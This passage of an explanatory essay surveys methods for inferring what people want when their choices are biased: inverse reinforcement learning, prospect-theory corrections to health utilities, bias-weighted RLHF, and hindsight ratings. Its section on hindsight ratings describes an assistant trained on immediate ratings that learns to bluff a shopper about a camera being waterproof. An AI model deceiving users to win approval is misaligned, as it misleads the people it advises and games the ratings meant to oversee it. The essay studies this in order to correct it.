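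They then rule out such cases with a condition that roughly means this: if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never leads her to choose vanilla. Under that condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's behaviour departs from the model and c how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Halving D therefore halves the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, their estimate of where the players were trying to land improved as well.

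Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function best fits the data and measure error by the distance between numbers. Doubling every utility changes the numbers a lot without changing any decisions, while changing a utility from 0.002 to −0.002 barely changes the number but can reverse a decision. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank possible courses of action.

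If behaviour varies smoothly with utility, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the conclusion about which option people prefer. In the Bradley-Terry model, a utility gap of 0.004 between A and B means that 50.1 percent of people choose A, and a gap of −0.004 means that 49.9 percent do. A near-even split may mean that people barely care about the choice, in which case the error does little harm, but it can also come from careless answers to an important question.

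Skalse and Abate also prove that a model can fail if it is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future. Suppose a loan gives a woman 900 units of utility this year and takes away 1,000 next year. If the model assumes she values next year's utility at 0.9 of this year's, it calculates that the loan is worth 900 − 900 = 0 units to her. If the true figure is 0.89, the loan is worth 900 − 890 = 10 units. With a large enough loan, the same 0.01 error would make the mistake about its value arbitrarily large. An error in β does not have this effect, because it multiplies every utility by the same number. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about β, and finds that the harm is also limited when people behave as if their rewards were slightly different from the true ones.

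The pessimistic results concern guarantees that hold for every possible reward function, including ones with enormous loans. A modeller who fits only a few weights, such as those on pay and sleep, rules out most of these functions, and Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions may help. But each restriction is another assumption about what people want. If purpose matters to people and the model has no weight for it, better data about pay and sleep will not correct the omission.

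### A user who filters out bad news

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an AI system can detect a bias in how its user learns from experience. For example, the paper's model could describe a woman who chooses a restaurant every week while an app records where she goes. The app can't see how good the meals are or what she thinks of them. Each week she guesses how good a meal would be at each restaurant, based on her past meals and some randomness, and goes to the one she guesses is best.

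In the simplest version, her bias is fixed. She recognises a good meal as good 75 percent of the time and mistakes a bad meal for a good one 15 percent of the time. If 60 percent of a restaurant's meals are good, the share that seem good to her is

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.51.

She therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased woman in a town where 51 percent of that restaurant's meals are good. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of data on where the two women eat is enough to tell them apart, and the classifiers they trained on simulated choices did no better than chance. With other error rates, the biased woman comes to prefer the worst restaurants, and the app still can't detect her bias.

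In the other version, which represents confirmation bias, the filter depends on what she already believes. She always notices a good meal, but the better she expects a restaurant to be, the less likely she is to notice a bad meal there. In one simulation, users noticed 25 percent of an option's failures when they expected it to succeed half the time, but only 4 percent when they expected it to succeed 80 percent of the time. Each failure that a user mistakes for a success makes her more confident in the option, so she is even less likely to notice the next failure.

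Experience may therefore never correct her. The simulated users chose between four options with success rates of 50, 80, 60 and 30 percent, and began with a high opinion of the first. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, they became stuck on it. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by not choosing the best option. A system that treated their choices as preferences would keep recommending the wrong option. It is an open question whether the system could detect this kind of bias from choices alone, because the impossibility proof covers only fixed biases.

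The system can detect confirmation bias by intervening to make the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user soon switches to another option, while a biased user mistakes the failures for successes and stays. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types almost completely when the system made users stick with the option, and 27 when they were free to leave. Letting them leave reduced the number of failures an unbiased user experienced from about 16 to 10.

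The biased users in this test were extreme cases, who at first noticed only about one failure in 3,600. The method also worked for some weaker biases, but the weakest took more than 600 rounds to detect or were never detected. It can fail completely for fixed biases. If a user never mistakes a failure for a success, a forced failure looks the same to her as to an unbiased user, so it provides no information about her bias.

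Biechy and colleagues don't recommend doing this to real users, who would probably give up long before the sixteenth failure. They think systems should never fabricate outcomes, and researchers should use real evidence in low-stakes settings where people have agreed to take part. They have not yet tested whether people filter evidence the way their model assumes.

The test also relies on the assumption that users want successes. Without it, staying with a failing option would not be evidence of bias. A woman who returns to a restaurant after 16 bad meals may be ignoring the evidence, or she may go there for the company.

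## Correcting answers with a model of the error

A modeller can't separate bias from preference using choices alone, and must also assume something about how people err. The correction is then mostly arithmetic. The modeller writes down how utility and bias combine to produce an answer, finds values for the bias parameters, and calculates the utility from the answer.

The earlier calculation for Joe used his choices in both displays of cake and fruit. If experiments on other customers have shown that the front position adds 1.5 to any food, one display is enough, because subtracting 1.5 from the cake's apparent advantage of 2 leaves 0.5. But if the front position adds 2.5 for Joe, he really prefers the fruit.

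Health economists have worked this method out in detail because their two standard ways of asking how bad an illness is give different answers.

### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

Health agencies measure the benefits of a treatment in *quality-adjusted life years*, which are years of life multiplied by a utility for the person's state of health. Full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, so ten years at 0.85 count as 8.5.

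In the *standard gamble*, a woman imagines living with chronic back pain for 20 years. Her alternative is a treatment that gives her 20 years of full health with probability p and otherwise kills her immediately. The interviewer varies p until she finds the two options equally good. If that happens at p = 0.85, and full health counts as 1 and death as 0, her utility for back pain is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method applied to health.

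The *time trade-off* involves no risk. The same woman compares 20 years of back pain with a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer varies the length of the shorter life. If she finds 15 healthy years equally good, the utility is 15/20, or 0.75.

The standard gamble usually gives a higher value than the time trade-off, though in theory the two should match. In *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019), 97 students valued three states of health with both methods. The average for the worst state was 0.52 with the standard gamble and 0.39 with the time trade-off. Curing someone of it for a year would therefore be worth 0.48 quality-adjusted life years by the standard gamble and 0.61 by the time trade-off, a difference that could decide whether a health service pays for the cure.

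### Correcting for loss aversion and distorted probabilities

The standard calculation assumes that people multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability. *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's description of how people actually choose between risks, differs in two main ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count λ times as much as gains of the same size. People also treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the distorted probability:

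w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

From choices about money, they estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and λ at 2.25.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, used prospect theory to correct people's answers about gambles. Their correction of the standard gamble takes life with back pain, which has utility u, as the woman's reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − u, and death is a loss of u. When she is indifferent, the two balance:

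w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u,

where w⁺ uses the γ for gains and w⁻ the γ for losses. Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

If λ is 1 and she doesn't distort probabilities, this reduces to u = p. With the 1992 estimates, she treats the 85 percent chance of a cure as if it were 65 percent and the 15 percent chance of death as if it were 22 percent. Her corrected utility is

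u = 0.654 / (0.654 + 2.25 × 0.217) = 0.57.

Back pain now looks much worse than it did at 0.85. The woman turned down gambles with a lower chance of success partly because she feared death so much, and anyone using the standard calculation would mistake that fear for a sign that her back pain was mild. Correcting only for loss aversion would lower the 0.85 to 0.72, and correcting only for distorted probabilities would lower it to 0.75.

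Lipman and colleagues correct the time trade-off for loss aversion as well. By choosing the shorter life, the woman gains 15 years of better health and loses 5 years with back pain. If every year counts equally, she is indifferent when

15 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 5 × u,

which again gives a u of 0.57. (The 0.85 and the 15 years are invented, so this agreement is an illustration and not evidence for the theory.)

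### Whether the corrected answers are better

In their own experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared two ways of asking about gambles. In one, people adjusted the probability of winning until they were indifferent between the gamble and a certain outcome. In the other, they adjusted the certain outcome. The correction removed the conflict between the two sets of answers. But whether a correction helps depends on the formula. *The internal consistency of the standard gamble* describes a test of five adjusted formulas, of which only one, which included loss aversion, made people's answers more consistent.

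Lipman and colleagues went further by measuring each student's own loss aversion, distortion of probabilities, and valuation of earlier and later years. For a mild condition, with slight problems in walking and usual activities, this correction lowered the standard gamble value from 0.75 to 0.51 and the time trade-off value from 0.67 to 0.49. The differences between the two methods were no longer statistically significant for any of the three conditions. But when the researchers described each student's biases with standard curves, such as Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the corrected values for the mild condition were further apart, at 0.60 for the standard gamble and 0.50 for the time trade-off.

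This suggests that the biases in prospect theory explain much of the disagreement, but two methods can give the same wrong number. A utility of 0.49 implies that a year with slight problems in walking and usual activities is worth less than half a year of full health. The official Dutch figure for the same condition is 0.876. The students' uncorrected answers were already lower than that, perhaps because the students were young and healthy, and the correction widened the gap. The students also made errors that prospect theory doesn't cover, since 29 of the 97 valued at least one condition below another that was plainly worse.

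Another check is to ask people whether they agree with the corrected values. In Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020), *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?*, 119 students saw the values their answers implied. They thought the time trade-off represented their views better than the standard gamble did, and when they could adjust the values, they lowered them on average.

Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, tried something similar with 150 members of the Dutch public. For a condition with moderate problems in self-care, usual activities and mood, the average answer was 0.80. People revised it to 0.76, while two versions of the correction gave 0.70 and 0.67. The correction therefore changed the answer in the right direction but may have gone too far, or people may have adjusted too little because they started from the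 number on the screen. We have no third measurement known to be right that could show which happened.

### Borrowed averages

Measuring each person's biases is slow. The students spent about 55 minutes on the experiment, and most of the measurements concerned their biases rather than the three conditions. Using published averages for everyone would be much easier, as in the calculation that turned 0.85 into 0.57.

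But loss aversion varies too much between people for an average to describe each of them. The median student had a λ of 2, the middle half ranged from 1 to 3.5, and 13 percent gave gains more weight than losses. If two people both answer 0.85 and neither distorts probabilities, the one with a λ of 1 has a true utility of 0.85, while the one with a λ of 3.5 has a true utility of 0.62. Applying a λ of 2.25 to both gives 0.72, which corrects the first person for a bias she doesn't have. In the Dutch sample, loss aversion showed no clear relationship to age, sex, education or income, so a modeller can't infer a person's λ from those traits.

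Using an average λ does less harm when the aim is to estimate a value for the whole population. The true utilities of those two people average 0.73, close to the 0.72 that the average λ gives. A health agency's larger problem is choosing which study's estimates to use. The students distorted probabilities far less than the 1992 estimates imply, with a median γ of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses. With those figures and a λ of 2, an answer of 0.85 becomes 0.69, compared with 0.57 under the 1992 estimates.

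A correction based on the median can miss biases that run in opposite directions. In the Dutch study, the median person valued earlier and later years equally, so such a correction would change nothing. It would leave errors in the answers of 86 percent of people, because 37 percent gave more weight to earlier years and 49 percent gave more to later ones.

The correction also depends on the person's reference point, which can't be inferred from her answer. If the woman with back pain compares everything with full health, both back pain and death are losses, λ cancels out, and her utility is 1 − w⁻(0.15), or 0.78. If she compares everything with death, both back pain and full health are gains, and her utility is w⁺(0.85), or 0.65. The same answer and parameters can therefore give a utility of 0.57, 0.65 or 0.78, depending on the reference point.

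People probably use several reference points. In *Decisions About Health*, Lipman (2020) varied whether the years at stake fell before or after the age that people expected to reach. People gave up fewer years and took smaller risks when the years fell before that age, as if they already regarded those years as theirs. In the 2022 study by Lipman and colleagues, the choice of reference point mattered most for the worst condition, which many people considered worse than death. Its average utility was −0.68 before correction and −0.94 or −3.41 afterward, depending on the reference point. At −3.41, one year in that condition would cancel out more than three years of full health.

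### Whether loss aversion is a mistake

A person with a high λ may actually suffer more from a loss than she would enjoy a gain of the same size. If so, a modeller who removes λ from her answers leaves out part of her welfare. Lipman cites a similar defence of distorted probabilities, that someone may decide certain outcomes deserve extra attention even if they are unlikely.

These points weaken the correction less than they seem to. A patient with back pain does not usually face a 15 percent chance of death. The woman's dread of dying may be reasonable, but it is a reaction to the interviewer's gamble, and including it would make her back pain look milder than it is. A modeller can therefore correct for λ without calling anyone irrational. Lipman and colleagues say in their 2019 paper that they use "bias" only in this sense.

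Health agencies can still consider dread and loss elsewhere in the decision. Lipman suggests that an agency might count loss aversion separately, as a premium for treatments that prevent people from losing their health. The agency would then be including loss aversion deliberately, rather than by accident as an uncorrected standard gamble does. But Lipman also concludes that too many questions remain open for health agencies to adopt the corrections widely.

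### When a known bias helps

The bias can also make a choice more informative about what someone prefers. Suppose a modeller thinks it equally likely that Joe prefers the cake by 1 unit or the fruit by 1 unit. With no bias and β at 1, seeing him take the fruit once would raise the probability that he prefers it from 50 to 73 percent. If the cake is at the front, and the front position adds 1.5, the same choice raises the probability to 83 percent, because Joe chose the fruit despite the display. If he takes the cake instead, the probability that he prefers cake rises only to 60 percent, since he might well have taken it even if he preferred the fruit. A modeller who ignored the display would overestimate this probability at 73 percent.

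In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan studied this effect with simulated people in small artificial worlds. They gave each simulated person one of eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism, random error or an exaggerated sense of control, and varied its strength. An observer who knew the kind and strength of the irrationality then tried to infer what the person wanted. For seven of the eight kinds, the observer learned more from the irrational person than from a perfectly rational one at at least one strength. The exception was a version of prospect theory's loss aversion, the bias that matters most in the health studies.

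A simulated driver shows why irrational behaviour can be more informative. The driver had to merge between two cars and had one of four possible sets of priorities, which differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever her priorities were, so the observer still gave the true ones a probability of about 25 percent, no better than chance. When she planned only three steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake the car in front if she cared enough about speed. The observer then gave the true priorities a probability of about 50 percent on average (geometric mean).

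The benefit depends on having the right model. When the observer treated biased people's errors as random, as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model does, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. But an observer given the kind of bias, even without its strength, usually did better than one that assumed random error.

This gives some support for borrowing averages. A λ of 2.25 is wrong for most people, but it may be closer to the truth than the value of 1 used in the standard calculation. However, each simulated person had only one bias, and the observer didn't have to work out which. The woman with back pain may be loss averse, inattentive and short-sighted.

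### Trusting some answers less

Prospect theory gives a formula for a few biases, but for most there is no formula to invert. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues avoid the need for one by giving less weight to answers that look biased. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the two responses and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. Each answer then gets its own rationality parameter,

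β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how suddenly it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. An answer with a D of 0.3 therefore has a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 has a β of only 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

Lowering β shrinks an answer's influence because of the way a reward model learns. If the model scores the chosen response d higher than the rejected one, the loss is −ln σ(βd), and its slope is

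−β × (1 − σ(βd)).

When the two responses start with equal scores, the slope is −β/2, so an answer with a β of 0.95 pushes the scores apart 19 times as strongly as one with a β of 0.05.

Suppose three people choose a biased response and one chooses the correct one. With β at 1 for everyone, the fitted gap is ln(1/3), or 1.1 in favour of the biased response. If D is 0.5 for the three biased answers and 0.3 for the correct one, the gap becomes about 2.6 in favour of the correct response. Giving everyone the same lower β would widen the gap of 1.1 but not reverse it.

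The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to provoke biases. A well-known question of this type describes Linda, a former philosophy student who is concerned about discrimination. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers paired a correct response to each question with a biased one, and labelled the biased response as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a small language model.

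On the larger set of about 29,000 questions, the resulting model chose the correct response 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for the same language model without this training. With β fixed at 1, the model learned to imitate the majority, so it chose correctly only 1.8 percent of the time. The method still reached 53.5 percent with five biased labels for every correct one. The training had no significant effect on a separate test of truthfulness.

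Judging the person's choice, and not just the question, was important. On the smaller set, a version that lowered β whenever a question seemed likely to provoke a bias scored 9.4 percent, about the same as no correction. That version gave equally little weight to people who had fallen for the bias and people who had avoided it. A version that judged only the chosen response scored 54.6 percent.

### Where the improvement came from

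The researchers generated all of these labels by a rule instead of collecting them from people, so the simulated annotators made only the kind of mistake the judge was looking for. They never misread a question, lacked an opinion or had different preferences from each other.

Every pair also contained one correct response and one biased response, so when the judge identified the biased one, it was in effect supplying the right answer. Because the labels favoured the wrong response three to one, the improvement over the untrained model must have come from the judge. The judge identified the biased response in 82.2 percent of cases on questions the researchers had set aside for tuning, and training on its verdicts alone might have worked at least as well. The researchers compared their method only with fixed or random values of β, so we can't tell whether the simulated human answers contributed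 anything.

The researchers chose the values of θ and k that best separated correct from biased answers on questions with known answers. They also used 20 such questions for each type of bias to find cases where the judge's scores were systematically backwards, and reversed those scores.

Across types of bias, the method's gains closely followed the judge's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean exactly the same order). On the 21 types where the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. On the four types where the judge was close to guessing, it raised the share by at most 1 point.

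With β fixed, the model already chose the wrong response about 98 percent of the time, so a poor judge had almost no room to make it worse. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that a poor judge did no damage, but one could do much more harm to a dataset in which most people had answered well.

These results support using the method when a judge can recognise an error that annotators often make, such as a mistake about probability. They provide much less evidence about how it performs on questions where nobody knows the correct answer.

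### Questions about how to live

In the earlier example of the two jobs, 73 percent of people chose the money over more sleep, which gave a fitted gap of 1 in favour of the money. A judge might suspect that people who choose the money are focusing too much on salary, and give those answers a D of 0.5 and the others a D of 0.3. With the same θ and k as before, the fitted gap becomes about 2.7 in favour of sleep. If the judge gave every answer a D of 0.3, the model would still favour the money. The model's recommendation therefore depends on a modest difference between the judge's D values, and there are no known answers for checking those values or choosing θ and k.

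Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only in situations where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda question, because logic determines the right answer. For the two jobs, the focusing illusion gives reason to suspect a mistake, but it doesn't show that a particular person who chose the better-paid job made one. She may want the money to pay for her children's education. To call her answer biased, the judge needs a view about what is good for her and information about her life that a comparison of two jobs doesn't contain.

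Lowering β also describes many biases poorly. When a salary figure pulls everyone's answers towards the money, the appropriate correction is to subtract that pull, as with Joe's cake. Reducing the weight of everyone who chose the money treats them as careless and leaves the decision to the people who chose something else.

The judge may have biases of its own. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared the moral decisions and advice of several language models with the decisions of a representative sample of Americans. In dilemmas that set a rule against the greater good, the models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded a question. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced both biases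 mainly to that training. Newer models may have different biases, so a modeller would have to test for them.

A judge with a preference for inaction might be biased against people who chose to leave a job, a marriage or a country, and a model of wellbeing that relied on that judge would then favour staying. Horter and colleagues showed their judge each pair of responses in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second. Asking each question in both a positive and a negative form would similarly help offset a tendency to say "no". Neither precaution would remove a preference for inaction, because staying in a marriage is the inactive option however the question is worded.

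## Correcting by better questions, more information and second thoughts

Inverting a formula for bias requires a good formula, and giving suspicious answers less weight requires a judge that can recognise a mistake. A modeller who has neither can keep the same statistical model and change the answers that go into it. She can ask the questions differently, let people reconsider, keep only some of the answers, or wait to ask until people know how things turned out. Each method assumes that some answers are better evidence than others.

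### Asking in both wordings, and asking for reasons

If two wordings produce different answers, an obvious remedy is to show people both. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, reviews two studies that did so with a choice framed as lives saved or lives lost. In both, the share of people who took the risky option fell between the shares under each wording alone. James Druckman, who ran one of the studies, treated the combined version as a measure of preferences unaffected by framing. McNeil, Tversky and Stephen Pauker, who ran the other, concluded only that when someone's choice changes with the wording, we don't have enough data to infer a preference. Their caution seems right, because we would also see a result in the middle if half the people looked only at the lives saved and half only at the lives lost.

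Researchers have also asked people to write down their reasons before choosing. This eliminated the framing effect in one experiment but only reduced it in three others. But giving reasons makes people worse at some tasks, including decisions that depend on feelings. If Hsee is right that people overrate sensible-sounding reasons, asking someone to justify her choice of job could make her focus even more on the salary.

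### Showing people that their choices conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it once she understood the conflict. This definition relies on the person's own judgment and treats her answer after seeing the conflict as the better one.

They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted certain rules to choose between lotteries for them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Anyone who declined a rule would choose for themselves. Around 85 percent accepted each of six standard rules, while only about 10 percent accepted the opposite rules, which the researchers had included to catch people who would agree to anything.

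The participants then chose between lotteries that tend to lead people to break these rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had declined it, a difference that chance could explain. In one example, a person is offered a 20 percent chance of $10, a 40 percent chance of $6 or a 20 percent chance of $7, and takes the chance of $10. When the $7 lottery is removed, she switches to the chance of $6. This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice.

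Finally, participants saw each conflict on a screen and could change their lottery choices, give up the rule, or do nothing. In 468 conflicts with the standard rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47 percent of the time, gave up the rule 13 percent of the time, and did nothing 37 percent of the time. With the opposite rules, they changed their choices to fit only 20 percent of the time and gave up the rule 35 percent of the time. So most people were not just obeying whatever rule was on the screen, although the 20 percent suggests that some were.

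The average hides large differences between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, for which people clearly revised more towards the standard rule than towards its opposite. They then tested the latter rule on 451 new participants online. People who had broken the rule revised 21 percent of their violations to fit it, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The effect is real, but most violations remained. Also, 51 percent of the new participants had accepted the opposite rule, so many may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

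Bayle and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four rules as mistakes. This may be too strong for one of the four, the consistency rule, which requires only that someone who picks A over B do so again when asked again. People revised 79 percent of their violations to fit it, but there were only seven violations of its opposite for comparison. The conclusion is better supported for the independence axiom, the rule that Allais's puzzle leads people to break. In the original online study of 500 people, participants revised 31 percent of violations to fit that axiom and 31 percent to fit its opposite. They may have rejected the axiom or been unable to follow it.

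### Mistakes or pressure to be consistent

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, presenting the same investments in several ways. One version might show a 50 percent chance of getting a further 50 percent chance of some income, and another simply a 25 percent chance of that income. Instead of stating any rules, the researchers then put two conflicting choices side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the procedure.

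Those 237 students revised conflicting choices 46 percent of the time. When the researchers showed them pairs that already agreed, they changed their answers only 1.9 percent of the time, so being asked again had little effect by itself. By the end of the second session, conflicts between different presentations had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible. But some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and this conflict was about as common at the end (14.2 percent) as at the start (13.9 percent). If the students had only been trying to look consistent, it should have declined too.

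In 46 percent of their explanations for revising a choice, students said the first choice had been a mistake, and in 38 percent they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both as support for the rule. But the second explanation should worry a modeller, because a preference someone formed during a survey may be poor evidence of what she wanted before it.

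One check is whether people revise towards the same answers on different days. People who are only tidying up their answers could settle on one consistent set of choices in the first session and a different one in the second. Before revision, 68.1 percent of choices matched across the two sessions, and afterwards 72.2 percent did. This suggests that revision brought people slightly closer to stable preferences.

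Revision also seems to have removed more noise than bias. The researchers estimated that the variance of the students' errors fell by about 70 percent, while average risk aversion did not change systematically. In a random utility model, this would look like a higher β with much the same utilities. And a person who overrates money in every version of a question would have no conflicting answers to revise.

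Benjamin and colleagues admit they put some pressure on the students. Students read on screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in the next. Because "but" hints at an error, the researchers now recommend "and". They also suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants found the rules attractive partly because nobody had pointed out any reasons for breaking them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such experiments as involving some "education" or "preaching". Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman avoided this by letting people revise earlier choices without mentioning any conflict. On an index where 1 is perfect consistency with standard theory, the average rose only from 0.68 to 0.76. Saying less reduces the pressure but also gives people less help in noticing their mistakes.

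### Setting aside suspect choices

Thoma defends a method from Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) that doesn't require anyone to revise anything. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose the cafeteria adds soup. Joe never takes the soup when cake or fruit is available, but still takes whichever of those two is at the front. Cake and fruit both rank above soup, but neither ranks above the other. If the kitchen can make only one of the three tomorrow, Joe's choices rule out soup but don't show whether it should make cake or fruit.

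The ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it can't be circular. If cake ranked above fruit, fruit above soup and soup above cake, Joe could never choose any of them from a counter with all three, because a higher-ranked option would always be available. But he does choose one. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

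To fill a gap, a modeller has to discard some choices. If the cake at the front hides the fruit behind it, she might discard the choices Joe made with that display. In all the remaining choices he takes the fruit over the cake, so the fruit ranks higher. If instead a sign beside the other display wrongly warned that the cake was stale, she might discard the choices he made there, and the cake would rank higher. The modeller trusts every choice until she has a reason to suspect the conditions in which the person made it, so the ranking depends on what she counts as a reason.

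### People whose choices stay the same

Another approach selects people instead of choices. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) relies on people who choose the same thing in every frame, and applies the idea to pension plans that enrol employees automatically.

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a well-known example in 2001. At a large American company, 49 percent of recently hired employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 86 percent were in it when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Suppose that the two groups of employees were alike and that nobody was put off the plan by being enrolled in it. Then 49 percent would join under either system, 14 percent would stay out under either, and 37 percent would accept whatever the company had set up. Among people who choose consistently, the share who prefer to join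 is

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.14) = 0.78.

We can't infer from this what the other 37 percent prefer. If they are like the consistent employees, 78 percent of the whole workforce prefers to join. If they are evenly split, the figure is about 68 percent, and if we assume nothing about them, it could be anywhere from 49 to 86 percent. People with a strong preference are more likely to act on it whatever the default, so those who accept the default may well have different preferences. Goldin and Reck therefore emphasise that extending the result to everyone requires evidence on how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame.

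A modeller could take a similar approach to the two jobs in Denver, describing them in several ways and relying on people who always pick the same one. But some of those people will be consistent because they have thought about sleep, and others because they only consider the salary.

### Informed people as a benchmark

People with consistent preferences may still be badly informed, so some economists use experts' choices as the benchmark. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues (2015) found that American shoppers bought the national brand of headache remedy 26 percent of the time when a cheaper store brand with the same active ingredient was available, compared with 9 percent for pharmacists. If pharmacists have similar tastes in headache remedies to other shoppers, most of the difference is probably due to what pharmacists know.

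Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky (2019) applied the idea to sugary drinks. They tested American households' knowledge of nutrition and asked people whether they had sugary drinks more often than they should. After allowing for differences in income, reported tastes and other characteristics, they estimated that the average household would drink 31 to 37 percent less of them if it had a dietitian's knowledge and perfect self-control.

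The method assumes that everyone else would choose what informed people choose if they had the same information. This requires informed and uninformed people to want the same things once the modeller adjusts for measured differences, which is less plausible for drinks than for pills. Someone who loves cola may be less likely to become a dietitian, and someone who says she drinks too much of it may be saying what she thinks she should.

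This is even harder to believe about careers. Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both, and we could similarly compare the two jobs by asking people who have done both. But those who stay in a job that leaves only six hours a night for sleep are probably the ones who cope best with little sleep, so their choices would overstate how good the job would be for someone who needs nine hours.

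### Asking after the consequences

A developer can also delay the question until raters have seen how an option turns out, instead of finding people who already know. Raters usually judge an AI system's advice as soon as they read it, so they have to predict whether it will help them, and the system can influence that prediction. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues show raters a simulation of what happens after someone follows the advice before asking for a rating. The method assumes that people judge an outcome better after seeing it than when predicting it.

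Imagine a shopper who needs a waterproof camera and an assistant that puts the chance that a cheap model is waterproof at 20 percent. (The numbers here are invented.) If the assistant says that it is waterproof, the shopper is delighted and rates the advice at 1. If it admits that it isn't sure and recommends a dearer model, she rates the advice at 0.5. Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to bluff. Now suppose she rates the bluff only after seeing a simulated holiday, giving 1 if the camera works and −1 if it fills with water. Its average rating is

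0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6,

so training favours the honest answer. The simulation can even come from the assistant's own estimate of what will happen, because the estimate stays at 20 percent whatever the assistant tells the shopper.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In simulations and in experiments with people, systems trained on hindsight ratings left users significantly better off than systems trained on immediate ratings, while users remained highly satisfied. Systems are usually trained on immediate ratings, and they can earn good ones by raising people's hopes.

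A simulation's developer still has to get the consequences right. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple query may not capture decisions that unfold over many stages, and proposes simulations that adapt to the user and the situation. The developer can check whether a camera is waterproof, but already needs a model of a woman's wellbeing to simulate how she will feel after two years of six-hour nights. If that model exaggerates the pleasure of a high salary, the simulation will too, and the ratings will appear to confirm the model.

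Real hindsight would avoid this problem, but not others. The students who held their hands in cold water had just experienced both trials, and most still chose to repeat the one with more discomfort. People also tend to judge a sensible decision harshly when it happens to turn out badly. Averaging over many outcomes would reduce that error, but a person sees only one outcome of a decision like choosing a career.

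### Changing what raters believe

Raters can also make mistakes about the system they are judging. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the short road saves time worth 10 units and a crash costs 100. If a rater thinks the car would crash 5 percent of the time, the short road is worth

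0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5,

so she prefers it to the long road, which is worth 0. If the true figure is 15 percent, the short road is worth −6.5, and her answer trains the car to do something dangerous. The researchers therefore use a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the value of each action depends on how the rater expects the system to behave afterwards. The best answers, on this view, come from raters with accurate expectations of what the system will be able to do after training.

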